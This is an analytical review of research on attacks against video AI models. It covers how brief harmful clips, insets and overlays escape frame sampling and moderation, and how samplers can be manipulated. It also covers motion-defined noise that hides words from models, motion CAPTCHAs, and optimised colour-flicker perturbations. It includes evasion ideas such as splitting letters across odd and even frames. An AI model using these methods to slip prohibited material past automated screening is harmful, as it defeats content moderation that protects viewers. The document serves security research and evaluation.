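Cao and colleagues illustrate their attack with a two-minute video from which a model receives 16 frames, about eight seconds apart. The formula gives a probability of 1 − 4/8, or one half, that the frames miss a four-second harmful clip (about 52% if the whole clip must fit inside the video). In the other half of the videos, the model receives one full-screen frame of the clip, so sampling alone cannot produce omission rates of 93% to 100%.

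A short calculation shows how often the model must have failed after receiving such a frame. Let m be the share of videos in which the sampler misses the clip, and s the share of the remaining videos for which the model still answers no. If the model always answers no when it receives no harmful frame, the omission rate R is

R = m + (1 − m)s

If m is 50%, s must be 86% to produce a rate of 93%, and 100% to produce a rate of 100%. Even in this example, the models would have to ignore or misread the harmful frame in most of the videos where they received it.

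The actual tests may have differed from the example. Cao and colleagues do not state how many frames each model received, and they give lengths for only nine of the attacked videos. These range from 1 minute 34 seconds to 2 minutes 39 seconds, with a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds. One of the three frame-replacement examples also contains a harmful segment of 14 seconds instead of four. An appendix lists the usual sampling rule for each model family, which allows an estimate for a two-minute video:

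| Model | Usual sampling rule | Estimated chance of missing four seconds | Measured omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 1 frame per second | 0% | 95% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 4 to 64 frames | 90% to 0% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 4 to 64 frames | 90% to 0% | 93% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 8 or 16 frames | 77% or 50% | 97% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 16 frames chosen by content | formula does not apply | 98% |

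LLaVA-Video-7B has the largest discrepancy. At one frame per second, it would receive four frames of every harmful clip, so sampling would explain none of its failures. If the tests capped the number of frames, sampling could explain some of those failures. A record of the selected frames would have shown whether sampling could explain the failures of each of the five models.

The same appendix contains a simulation of 10,000 random insertions for each combination of clip length and frame budget. With 16 frames, any clip shorter than 6% of the video contained at most one sampled frame. Cao and colleagues cite this result to justify using four-second clips in minute-long videos. But in a one-minute video, 16 frames are four seconds apart, so a four-second clip always contains at least one.

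They also describe the risk of a miss as growing exponentially with video length. By the formula, doubling the length at a fixed frame budget doubles the gap between sampled frames and halves the chance of catching a short clip, so the risk approaches certainty, but not exponentially. With 32 frames from an hour-long video, the chance of missing a four-second clip is about 97%. Sampling alone could explain nearly all failures at that length, but the attacked videos whose lengths are known are much shorter.

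Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) later counted the harmful frames directly in *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*. They inserted four-second harmful clips into 48 videos and sampled 32 frames uniformly from each video. On average, 0.92 of the 32 frames were harmful. The formula gives 0.91, since the videos lasted about 136 seconds and the sampled frames were therefore about 4.4 seconds apart. At that spacing, a four-second clip can contain at most one sampled frame, so roughly nine in ten selections included a harmful frame.

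In the same study, six open models with uniform sampling failed to recognise the inserted event in 93% to 99% of videos, averaged over six categories of harm. The test clips also had small pixel changes meant to deceive a different kind of sampler. These changes did not affect which frames the uniform sampler chose, and in a smaller test with Qwen3-VL-8B, different kinds of pixel change all gave the same failure rate, 87.5%.

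For videos of about two minutes, therefore, most failures under frame replacement probably occur after sampling. This suggests suppression, but a model can also answer no because a single frame is ambiguous. A still from a theft may look like someone shopping, and one from a fight may look like an embrace. All five models in the original tests also missed every pornographic replacement clip, and ambiguity explains those failures much less well because pornography is usually recognisable from a still.

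### When every frame carries the content

Averaged over the five models, the omission rate was about 97% for frame replacement, 87% for the corner inset and 89% for the overlay. Putting harmful material in every frame lowered the rate by at most about ten points. The comparison is imperfect because the material fills the screen in frame replacement but is small in the inset and semi-transparent in the overlay.

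The effect of repetition is clearest for pornography. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B missed all the brief full-screen replacement clips in this category but only 41% of the corner insets, which were small but appeared in every frame. The other two LLaVA models also recognised more of the insets than the full-screen clips. Cao and colleagues suggest that the LLaVA models did better on the insets because these models preserve more spatial detail.

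Enlarging the inset, even to 30% of the frame's width and height, barely improved the results of VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video. In a separate test of LLaVA-Video-7B on 50 videos, the omission rate fell below 20% in all three categories only when the inset reached half the frame's width and height (a quarter of its area).

At full size, the inset covers the entire original video, so this setting tests how well the model recognises the harmful clips on their own. It recognised all the pornography, but its results for crime still fluctuated as the inset grew from 60% to 100% of the frame's width and height. Some of its failures on crime may therefore reflect a general difficulty with those clips rather than how they were hidden. The other four models were not tested this way.

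Changing the overlay's opacity from 30% to 70% had little effect on three of the models and helped the other two only slightly. At 70%, the harmful clip is more prominent than the original video, yet the lowest omission rate was 42%. Cao and colleagues attribute this to a language model that gives too little weight to visual evidence. Another possible cause is the blend itself, which resembles a double exposure. An encoder trained mostly on ordinary pictures may not represent either scene properly.

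### What the encoder recognises

Cao and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing LLaVA-Video-7B with SigLIP, the visual encoder inside it. For each category, they took 100 harmless videos and 100 with inserted harmful material. They classified the videos from the encoder's output alone, then ran the full model on the same inputs. Both performed well on the harmless videos, but the full model was much less accurate than the encoder on the harmful ones in all three categories.

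The encoder can identify harmful material only if the sampled frames contain it. For the videos that only the encoder classified correctly, the model therefore lost the information after encoding. This is more direct evidence of suppression than the omission rates, but it covers only one model, and the description of the test does not specify how many videos used each method of insertion.

The test is weaker evidence about where in the model the loss occurs. Cao and colleagues attribute it to the stage that combines visual and text tokens, but it could also occur in the compression step or the projector, which lie between the encoder and the answer. A classifier built to detect one kind of content also has an easier task than a general model answering a question. A model strongly inclined to answer "no" would show the same pattern of high accuracy on harmless videos and low accuracy on harmful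 ones.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Cao and colleagues are concerned about people who skim a video and rely on a model's summary to warn them of anything harmful. Their experiments instead asked the model questions that already named the harm. This probably makes the test easier, because a summary must leave out most of a video, and a model that has not been told to look for violence is less likely to mention four seconds of it. In their later study of samplers, requests for a summary often produced more failures than direct questions, although the clips also had pixel changes designed to mislead the sampler.

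A yes answer can also be misleading. In a follow-up to the original tests, Cao and colleagues asked for the harmful event's time, screen position and description, and they published nine cases in which the model had correctly answered yes. The model gave the wrong time range in all nine. In four, it placed the start of the event after the end of the video, once at 102 minutes in a video shorter than three minutes. For a clip that showed a theft, it described a woman with long blonde hair speaking in a hospital. Such answers are counted as successes in the omission rate, which may therefore underestimate how often the models failed to identify the inserted event.

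Zhu and colleagues used a stricter scoring rule in 2026. They counted a yes as a no if the answer clearly described something other than the harmful material. They also counted refusals as detections, assuming the harmful material had triggered the model's safety training. Results from the two scoring systems are therefore not directly comparable.

An omission rate also needs a baseline, because a model that answered no to every question would score 100%. ShareGPT4Video missed all the pornography in all three attacks. Those results alone cannot show whether the attacks hid the material or the model would have answered no without them.

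### Whether people would see it

Cao and colleagues assumed that people would see the harmful material, without testing it on viewers. They chose a clip length, inset size and opacity that they judged would keep it visible, and published example frames. In the later study, they acknowledge that they based their claim that the events remain identifiable on their own inspection and did not collect ratings from recruited observers.

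The assumption is most convincing for frame replacement, because anyone watching attentively would notice four seconds of unrelated full-screen footage. It is less certain for the inset, which measures 384 by 216 pixels in a 1,920 by 1,080 video and sits in a corner, where a viewer following the main action may not look. With the overlay, viewers would almost certainly notice something wrong with the picture but might not be able to tell what the harmful clip showed.

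The imagined user, who skims the video, may skip the same four seconds that the sampler does. The claim that the material is plainly visible applies to a person who watches the whole video, such as a human moderator or a viewer who comes across the video after it has passed a platform's automatic check. The experiments therefore support a concern about automated screening more directly than one about people who read summaries while they skim.

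### Samplers that look for the content

Prompt-guided sampling can retain more of the relevant frames. Cao and colleagues tested three such samplers on frame-replacement videos with six open models and a limit of 32 frames. The average failure rate was 17% with FRAG, which ranks frames only by relevance, and 30% with AKS, which also spreads the selected frames over the video. It was 42% with Differential Keyframe Selection, which avoids similar frames and so keeps fewer from the same clip. FRAG and AKS kept 3.5 to 3.8 of the four harmful frames available at one frame per second.

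These results suggest that the models can recognise the harmful clips when they receive enough frames of them. With FRAG, ShareGPT4Video recognised 64% of the pornographic clips and VideoLLaMA2 recognised 81%, although both had missed every pornographic replacement clip in the original tests. One harmful frame among 32 usually did not affect the answer, but three or four usually did. Sparse sampling therefore contributes to the failures even when it catches part of the clip, because it leaves too few harmful frames to influence the model.

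The test favoured prompt-guided sampling because the samplers searched for frames that matched a caption of the harmful clip, and a real moderator would not have that caption. The benefit also depended on the proportion of candidate frames selected. When AKS chose 32 frames from about 136 candidates, it kept an average of 1.69 of the four harmful frames. When it chose only 16, it kept none, although uniform sampling would be expected to include a harmful frame in slightly under half of the videos.

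Prompt-guided samplers can also be manipulated. Cao and colleagues made small changes to the harmful clip that lowered the relevance scores the samplers gave it, so the samplers selected fewer of its frames. Average failure rates rose to between 84% and 97%, although the models and samplers were unchanged. Searching for relevant content therefore makes a sampler more reliable against a simple insertion, but the relevance score introduces a new target for attackers.

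### Newer and closed models

The five models in the original tests date from 2024, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues excluded larger models because their hardware could not run them. The later study of samplers found the same weakness in newer open models. With uniform sampling, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2-8B failed on 93% to 97% of the videos.

In 2026, Zhu and colleagues used the same three kinds of insertion with 32 frames and a slightly different set of five open models. They were testing whether defences could recover the missing content, so they kept only videos that had already deceived the model. Their results therefore cannot confirm the original omission rates. The study also shares several authors with the two earlier ones, so it is not fully independent of them.

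There appears to be no published replication on closed models. Cao and colleagues left these models out of their controlled comparison of samplers because outsiders can neither inspect nor replace the samplers. Frame replacement could still be tested on closed models, since the test requires only a modified video and the model's answer.

The original study suggests that closed models may have the same weakness, citing Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it describes as sampling 16 frames per video. But at Google's current default of one frame per second, a four-second clip would contribute about four frames however long the video was, so if the model failed to report the clip, the failure would have to arise after sampling. A half-second clip would fall completely between the sampled frames about half the time.

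## Images that people assemble across frames

Individual frames of the clips that Cao and colleagues hid in ordinary videos showed recognisable scenes. Other videos show people a picture that no single frame contains. A viewer can follow a scene or read a word while the video plays, but a paused frame shows only slivers of the picture or random dots. A model can analyse each of many frames correctly and still miss the content.

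Researchers have built such videos in two ways. Some cut an ordinary scene into fragments and show them in quick succession, so that visible persistence may help a person join them. Others hide a shape in moving noise, where people can see it only because its dots move differently from the dots around it (motion-defined form). Placing the fragments side by side restores the picture, but noise frames placed side by side still show only noise. A model can therefore fail on the two kinds of video for different reasons.

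### Scenes cut into strips

In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can join fragments of a scene. They took videos and multiple-choice questions about everyday actions from the NExT-QA collection, removed the sound, and replaced each frame with four masked copies. Each copy shows 24 of the frame's 128 vertical strips, about 19% of the picture, on a black background. The visible strips change from copy to copy, so every part of the picture appears within a short time.

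Some questions are too hard for a model even with the original video. To exclude them, Sethuraman and colleagues calculated what they call the temporal binding success rate, or binding score for short:

binding score = questions answered correctly on both versions ÷ questions answered correctly on the original

If a model answers 100 questions correctly on the original videos and 11 of those correctly on the masked ones, its binding score is 11%.

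Five models answered 196 questions about events over time. One of the answer options was "Cannot determine from the video".

| | Accuracy, original videos | Accuracy, masked videos | Binding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 92% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 8% | 11% |
| GPT-5-nano | 57% | 19% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 45% | 6% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54% | 6% | 8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 43% | 3% | 1% |

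On 183 questions about spatial details, accuracy fell from 94% to 86% for people, from 82% to 16% for Gemini and from 71% to 31% for GPT-5-nano. Small differences in these figures mean little. For example, GPT-5-nano's binding score is 35%, although its two accuracies allow at most 33% (19 out of 57).

The human scores come from five students. The main text gives a sample size of only 25 questions, although the appendix describes what seems to be a larger study. The students answered each question on the original video before they saw the masked version. Sethuraman and colleagues left an interval between the two to reduce the effect of memory, but do not say how long it was.

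### What people need from the strips

The masking preserves information only approximately, although Sethuraman and colleagues describe it as redistributing information without destroying any. Each masked frame shows 24 of the 128 strips, so showing all of them takes six masked frames. Each original frame has only four copies, so at most 96 of its strips, or three quarters of the frame, appear. The missing quarter comes from copies of the next frame, in which the scene may have moved a little.

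The loss made little difference to people. In a smaller test with 25 videos per setting, they still scored 100% with two copies per frame instead of four, although at most 48 of the 128 strips then appeared. Perhaps they did not need to assemble the whole picture, because the visible strips are spread out like a view through a fence, and a person may recognise some actions from one such frame. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that they have no single-frame baseline for this test. People can therefore understand the masked videos, but it is unclear how much of this is due to visible persistence.

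People's scores also depended on the direction of the strips, falling to 20% when the 24 strips were horizontal instead of vertical. The three open models averaged 0% with the horizontal strips. With 256 narrower vertical strips, people scored 80%. Sethuraman and colleagues do not explain the drop with horizontal strips, and they describe people as nearly perfect across all the settings.

### Sampling, guessing and declining to answer

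Masking multiplies the number of frames by four, which makes sparse sampling more damaging. The three open models received 64 frames per video and GPT-5-nano received 75. In a 40-second clip, 64 frames are about 0.6 seconds apart, so neighbouring sampled frames contain strips from different moments, which may not fit together even if a model combines them.

Gemini scored only 8% even though it received 24 frames per second, which Sethuraman and colleagues cite as evidence that sampling is not the whole explanation. GPT-5-nano's result supports them, because it scored higher with what were probably far fewer frames. But even at 24 frames per second, Gemini may have missed most of the masked frames. Sethuraman and colleagues call the number of copies the "FPS multiplier", which suggests that the masked videos play at four times the original frame rate. A 30 frames-per-second source would then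 become a 120 frames-per-second file, and Gemini would receive one masked frame in five.

When Sethuraman and colleagues removed the option to decline, Gemini's accuracy on the masked videos rose from 8% to 40% and its binding score from 11% to 51%. GPT-5-nano's binding score rose from 35% to 61%. Some of the additional correct answers may be guesses based on the wording of the questions, but the researchers did not test the models without the video to see how many. The 8% probably understates what Gemini could make out, and the 40% may overstate it.

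The open models scored between 2% and 6% on these questions even when they had to choose an answer. Random guessing would score 20% with five options and 10% with ten, so failing to see the scene does not fully explain the low scores. The models may often have given no valid answer or systematically favoured wrong options.

### The same pieces side by side

A separate test reduces the problem of sampling. Sethuraman and colleagues cut still pictures into four quadrants and showed them either one at a time, as a four-frame video, or together in a two-by-two grid. They chose pictures that could not be understood from any single quadrant. Some had different objects in different quadrants, such as a cat in one and a dog in another, and the question was about both. Others had a word printed across the centre, so the cuts ran through its letters.

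| | One quadrant at a time | Four quadrants together |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 6 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 48 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 2 | 49 |

*Scores out of 100.*

All four models did much better on the grid, which requires no joining, than on the sequence. If the models received all four frames, this gap is the expected result of a failure to combine them.

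The scores combine two different tasks. A model can name a cat and a dog just by retaining what it detected in separate frames, but it has to join shapes to read a word whose letters have been cut apart. People may have relied on memory as well as visible persistence, depending on how long each quadrant stayed on screen, which Sethuraman and colleagues do not specify.

They also use this result to interpret the strip videos, and write that a grid of the same masked frames recovers most of the loss. But the grid contained quadrants of still pictures, not strips from the videos. The test is good evidence that the models have trouble joining fragments, but it cannot show how much of Gemini's drop from 74% to 8% comes from that trouble.

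### Inside one model's encoder

Sethuraman and colleagues looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model. They gave it four frames of 448 × 448 pixels and traced how the visual encoder processed them.

The encoder's first layer merges the frames in pairs, one with two and three with four. It applies almost identical filters to both frames of a pair (their cosine similarity is 0.996, where 1 means exactly the same pattern). The layer therefore roughly averages the two frames and keeps hardly any information about what changed between them. If each frame shows one quadrant of a picture, the first pair contains the left half and the second pair the right half.

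*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026), a study of how video models use information about time, supports the same conclusion. Shuffling the merged groups had an effect equivalent to that of shuffling the frames, which rules out the merging layer as an independent source of information about order.

The next 32 layers use attention, which updates each token with information from other tokens. Qwen2.5-VL divides its 2,048 tokens into windows of 64, so a token can draw on only 3.1% of the visual input. Four of the layers nominally use full attention, but Sethuraman and colleagues measured no attention between the two frame groups in any of the 32 layers. The encoder therefore processes each half of the picture without information from the other half.

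The language model can later attend to the tokens from both groups. Any joining across groups must happen in the language model, using tokens that describe two incomplete pictures.

To test whether this affects answers, Sethuraman and colleagues showed the model a diagram of labelled points joined by lines and asked which points were connected to point B. With complete frames, it correctly named D and F. When the line from B to F crossed from one frame group to the other, the model missed that connection and named C instead. Thickening the line from 1 to 10 pixels made no difference. The model had no trouble when a line crossed between two windows of the same frame group.

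The model could still count objects and answer questions about their positions when the picture was split into quadrants. It seems able to combine separate objects from different frame groups, but not the two halves of a line. This would also explain its difficulty with words cut through the middle.

This evidence comes from a few synthetic pictures. Sethuraman and colleagues repeated each test five times, but at a setting that removes randomness from the model's answers, so five identical answers provide little more evidence than one. They also did not retrain or alter the encoder to let the groups exchange information, which would directly test whether the separation causes the failure.

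The finding may not hold for Gemini or GPT-5-nano. Outsiders cannot inspect their encoders, and the same wrong answers could result from sampling, compression or the language model. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, an open model with a different design, also failed both tests of joining, but Sethuraman and colleagues did not examine its encoder.

To test whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents motion, researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the encoder's output whether the camera was zooming in, zooming out, panning left or panning right. It was correct 39.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The encoder retains little information about the direction of movement, so it is poorly suited to recognizing shapes that only movement reveals.

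### Shapes hidden in moving noise

*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpookyBench, a set of 451 videos in which every frame looks like random noise. It contains 210 videos of words or short phrases, 184 of single objects and 57 of moving scenes.

A video of a word starts with a mask, a stencil that marks which pixels belong to the letters. Two sheets of random black and white specks then slide in opposite directions, one visible inside the letters and the other outside them:

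inside the mask: frame t at (x, y) = N₁(x, y + vt)

outside the mask: frame t at (x, y) = N₂(x, y − vt)

N₁ and N₂ are the sheets of noise, v is their speed in pixels per frame, and a sheet that slides off one edge returns at the other. When v is 2, the specks inside a letter move two pixels one way each frame, while those outside move two pixels the other way. The letters stay still. Both sheets have the same mixture of black and white, so the letters are no lighter or darker than their surroundings in any frame, and averaging the frames would turn both areas the same grey.

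The videos of objects work the same way. For moving scenes, Upadhyay and colleagues used depth maps, pictures whose brightness represents distance. Specks move where the depth falls within a chosen range and stay still everywhere else.

Six people watched all the videos and typed what they saw. They identified 98.9% of the words, 98.2% of the objects and 94.3% of the moving scenes, or about 98% overall. All 29 models in the main results scored 0%, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B.

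Upadhyay and colleagues had told the models that the content was visible only through changes over time. Step-by-step instructions for finding it did not help either. GPT-4o also found no correct answers when it applied a more lenient standard, judging whether each answer had roughly the right meaning. Qwen models often answered "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video contained. Other answers repeated the question, listed timestamps or described cats and buildings. One accurately described the individual frames, stating that the video appeared to be random pixels with no text.

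### How many frames people need

Upadhyay and colleagues also reduced the videos' frame rate. Three people watched 120 of the videos at five different rates, and four models received versions reduced in the same way.

| Frames per second | People, all videos | People, words only | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 10.8% | 0% |
| 10 | 59.4% | 35.8% | 0% |
| 20 | 95.0% | 95.8% | 0% |
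| 30 | 95.6% | 95.8% | 0% |

As the frame rate falls, the specks move further between frames, which makes their direction harder to see. At one frame per second, people did no better than the models. If a system samples at that rate, its failure on these videos does not show whether the model itself can perceive motion.

At 20 or 30 frames per second, the gap between people and models is much more informative. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that sampling does not explain the gap, but they do not report how many frames each model's sampler kept in this test, so sampling may have caused some of the failures.

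Upadhyay and colleagues also report that words were almost never detected below a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.5 decibels, while accuracy was 85.7% above it. The corresponding thresholds were 6 decibels for objects and 9 for moving scenes. These figures appear to describe models rather than human vision, because the graph of the results compares two ways of prompting, but Upadhyay and colleagues do not name the models.

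It is unclear how such success fits with the 0% scores. The word videos average about 8 decibels on two of the four signal-to-noise measures that Upadhyay and colleagues define. This is well above the threshold, yet no model read a single word. The threshold must therefore apply to a different measure or to videos in which the words were easier to detect.

### Training on the noise videos

Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether models fail only because they have never seen videos like these. They trained InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 100, 400 or 1,100 of the videos, making up to 30 passes through the set, but both models still scored 0% on the test videos.

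Upadhyay and colleagues also tried an easier task, in which a network only had to detect whether a noise video contained hidden content. V-JEPA 2, trained on video, and DINOv3, trained on still images, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers attribute these failures to the architecture of current models.

The results do not establish that. Even on the training videos, the two networks reached only 52% to 56%. Large networks can often memorise a small set of examples without learning the underlying pattern, so failing to fit about a thousand clips may indicate a problem with the training or the input.

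The frame size may be a problem. The original videos measure 960 × 540 pixels, with specks one to three pixels wide, but the networks received 256 × 256 frames. If Upadhyay and colleagues shrank the frames instead of cropping them, each new pixel covered an area nearly four original pixels wide, which would have blurred much of the noise before the networks could analyse its motion.

They also report 0% for Qwen3-VL-8B on detecting hidden content. The task has two equally common answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. A score of zero suggests that the model did not produce usable answers.

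### Motion as a test for bots

Websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, to block automated visitors. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a CAPTCHA based on motion-defined form. A three-second video plays in a loop at 30 frames per second, and the visitor chooses one of six answers.

The 600 puzzles are of three kinds, with 200 of each. In the first, the dots that form a four-character text drift in one direction while the background dots drift in the opposite direction. The second shows a rotating three-dimensional object within a field of moving dots. The third shows a human action as a few moving points of light at the body's joints, among other drifting points.

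Thirty people, each tested on a sample of 60 puzzles, averaged 99.6%. Zhang and colleagues also tested ten models through Browser Use, software that lets a language model operate a web browser. The models' averages ranged from 13.8% to 16.8%, with GPT-5.4 scoring highest, compared with 16.7% for random guessing.

GPT-5.4 did slightly better, at 20.8%, when it used its built-in ability to control a computer. That is about 125 correct answers out of 600, when guessing would average 100. Guessing would score that high less than 1% of the time, but Zhang and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and control software, which makes one lucky result more likely.

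Seven of the ten models in Browser Use scored exactly 13.5% (27 out of 200) on the text puzzles. They may have defaulted to the same answer position each time. If so, their scores reflect how often that position was correct.

The agents worked from screenshots, which do not capture motion. A single frame is designed not to reveal the shape, so a person who saw only one screenshot would probably have to guess too. Several screenshots taken a second or more apart might not help much, since people identified none of the SpookyBench videos at one frame per second. The browser results show that agents working from screenshots cannot pass the CAPTCHA, but not that the models would fail if their input included the motion.

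Zhang and colleagues made a second version of every puzzle without the background dots. The answers, instructions and web page remained the same.

| Puzzle | People, full version | Best Browser Use score, full version | Best Browser Use score, foreground only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100% | 17.0% | 100% |
| Rotating object | 100% | 17.0% | 75.5% |
| Human action | 98.8% | 20.5% | 29.5% |

The text results show that the agents could operate the page and read the characters once the background was removed. But removing the background also makes the characters visible in a single screenshot, so the improvement does not show whether the agents had failed because they could not perceive motion or because they never received it in their input.

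Even with the background removed, the models could hardly identify the human actions from a few points of light, although people recognised all of them. Hiding the moving points among others therefore cannot be the main reason the models failed on these puzzles.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the ten models without the browser, giving them frames taken directly from the videos at ten frames per second. Accuracy on the full puzzles was between 17.0% and 20.9%, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring highest. This is stronger evidence of a weakness in perceiving motion, because the models received a sequence of about 30 closely spaced frames.

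However, the 99.6% human score comes from videos at 30 frames per second. In SpookyBench, people identified only 35.8% of the words at 10 frames per second. The two sets of videos differ, and choosing from six answers is easier than naming a word without options, so people would probably still do much better than the models at that rate. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the difference.

### Computing the motion first

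An ordinary computer program can recover many of these hidden shapes by computing optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each small part of the picture moves between frames. In a SpookyBench word video, the estimated motion goes one way inside the letters and the opposite way outside them, so the boundary between the two directions traces the letters.

Upadhyay and colleagues calculated this boundary with an optical-flow method published in 2003 and drew it over the noise frames. The two models they tested, which had scored 0% on the unmodified videos, could then identify many of the words and objects:

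| Model | Words | Objects | Moving scenes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.0% | 70.5% | 1.8% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 83.3% | 3.5% | 59.1% |

This is the clearest evidence that the models fail at extracting the motion. The frames contain enough information to reveal the shape, and the models can often recognise it once a program has turned the motion into a visible outline. The result also weakens the claim that moving noise can reliably keep content from machines.

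The method barely helped with moving scenes. A person or an animal has parts that move in different directions, which breaks the outline into pieces. Frame differencing, or subtracting each frame from the next, might work better. The background specks in these videos stay still, so subtraction should remove them and leave mainly the moving region. Upadhyay and colleagues mention frame differencing as a routine technique but report no results for it.

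Upadhyay and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Tangemann and colleagues compared ways of separating moving dot patterns from their background. A model based on how the brain's visual cortex detects motion matched human performance, while 40 neural networks built to calculate optical flow failed.

A language model that can write and run code could, in principle, use code to calculate the motion. A score of 0% for the model alone therefore may not apply to a product that gives it such tools, as the ChatGPT app may do with uploaded video. Upadhyay and colleagues did not test this.

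Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker is an agent that looks at screenshots and clicks on the page. An attacker could instead record the video and process it with a separate program, but their experiments do not test the CAPTCHA against this. They cite a 2012 attack that broke an earlier animated CAPTCHA using information recovered from its frames.

None of these tests included the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The most recent models in SpookyBench are from the generation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL, while the CAPTCHA tests include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models, or the same models given more frames per second, could score higher.

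The experiments also used harmless scenes, words and objects, and did not test whether prohibited material could get past a moderation system. Both kinds of video are unusual because every frame is either mostly black or full of noise, so a system could flag them for human review without identifying what they show.

A less conspicuous approach might be to put some of a message's letters in the odd frames and the rest in the even ones. None of the three groups tested this, but their results and how sampling works suggest two ways a model could miss the message. A sampler with an even stride would pass on only one set of letters. A model that received both sets might still fail to join them, as happened with the words cut into quadrants.

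## Flicker that cameras and models register and people overlook

Models respond to flicker perturbations that people ignore or take for a change in the lighting, whereas in the videos described so far, people see something that a model misses. Researchers have added flicker to the frames of video files and to the lamps that light a scene during filming.

### From a few frames to every frame

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, designed to make a model give a wrong answer. In 2018, Xingxing Wei and colleagues published *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, which described an attack that concentrated the change in as few frames as possible. They added up the size of the perturbation in each frame and penalised the sum, which tends to leave most frames untouched. The networks they attacked processed a video one frame at a time and carried a running summary forward,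 so changing one frame could affect how the network processed later ones. A sampler that skips every altered frame removes the attack.

Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, altered every frame instead of only a few. They credit Wei and colleagues with the first attack on an action recogniser whose inner workings the attacker knows, but argue that isolated altered frames look unnatural and are easier for people to notice.

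### One colour offset per frame

The flicker is very simple. Each altered frame is

altered frame t = original frame t + (r_t, g_t, b_t)

For each frame, the attack adds one number to the red value of every pixel, one to the green and one to the blue, so the frame's tint or brightness changes slightly but no pattern appears. The main target, an action recogniser called I3D, takes 90 consecutive frames, so the whole perturbation is 270 numbers, compared with about 13.5 million pixel values in the clip.

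To find these numbers, the attacker needs complete access to the network, including its weights. A program adjusts the offsets step by step to minimise

λ(β₁D₁ + β₂D₂) + L

D₁ is the average squared size of the offsets. D₂ penalises rapid changes and sudden spikes. It adds the average squared difference between consecutive frames' offsets to a similar measure of how abruptly that difference changes. The constants λ, β₁ and β₂ set the weight of each penalty.

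L measures how far the network is from making the desired mistake. It falls to zero once a wrong label leads the correct one by a chosen margin, such as five percentage points. After that, only the penalties remain, so the program makes the flicker smaller and smoother as long as the wrong label keeps that lead.

The two penalties involve a trade-off between smaller offsets and slower change. Pony and colleagues tested each one separately on a clip of a person juggling. When they penalised only size, the offsets averaged 3.0% of the range from black to white and changed by an average of 4.8% from frame to frame. When they penalised only rapid change, the offsets averaged 7.5% but changed by an average of 2.2%. They found the second version less noticeable, although its offsets were more than twice as large.

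### How often the flicker worked

Some perturbations were made for a single video, some for all videos of one type of action, and some, called universal perturbations, for any video. Besides I3D, the attacks were tested on R3D, MC3 and R(2+1)D, which each take 16 consecutive frames. All four networks were trained on Kinetics-400, and the tests excluded clips that a network already misclassified without the attack.

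| Flicker designed for | Network | Clips misclassified | Average offset | Average change between frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One video | I3D | 100% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| One video | R(2+1)D | 93.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| One type of action | I3D | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| Any video | I3D | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Any video | R3D | 90.3% | 17.8% | 25.5% |
| Any video | R(2+1)D | 79.0% | 18.1% | 21.0% |
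| Any video | MC3 | 77.1% | 18.3% | 24.5% |
| Any video, any starting frame | I3D | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

*Offsets and changes are percentages of the full range from black to white.*

An average offset of 1% is only two or three steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A pattern that has to work on any video needs offsets of about 40 steps.

Pony and colleagues also compared the universal pattern with random ones. In one comparison, each offset jumped at random between the lowest and highest values in the designed pattern. In another, they kept the designed values but shuffled them across frames and colours. The results for I3D were:

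| Largest offset allowed | Designed flicker | Random extremes | Shuffled flicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.2% | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 23.6% | 22.9% |
| 15% | 78.1% | 34.2% | 29.3% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% |

The flicker's design matters, since shuffling the same values removed more than half of the effect at every strength. But the networks are also vulnerable to random flicker, which at the highest strength was enough to make I3D misclassify nearly half of the clips.

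This baseline also matters for transfer, in which a pattern designed for one network misleads another. The pattern for R(2+1)D misled R3D on 74.6% of clips, but random flicker of comparable strength already misled R3D on 55% to 58%, so the design added only about 17 points. Pony and colleagues could not test transfer between I3D and the other networks because I3D takes a different number of frames.

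### Whether people notice

Flicker in an ordinary video file is usually too slow for people to see as steady light. If people overlook it, it is because the changes are small or gradual, or look like the effect of passing clouds, a faulty lamp or a camera adjusting its exposure.

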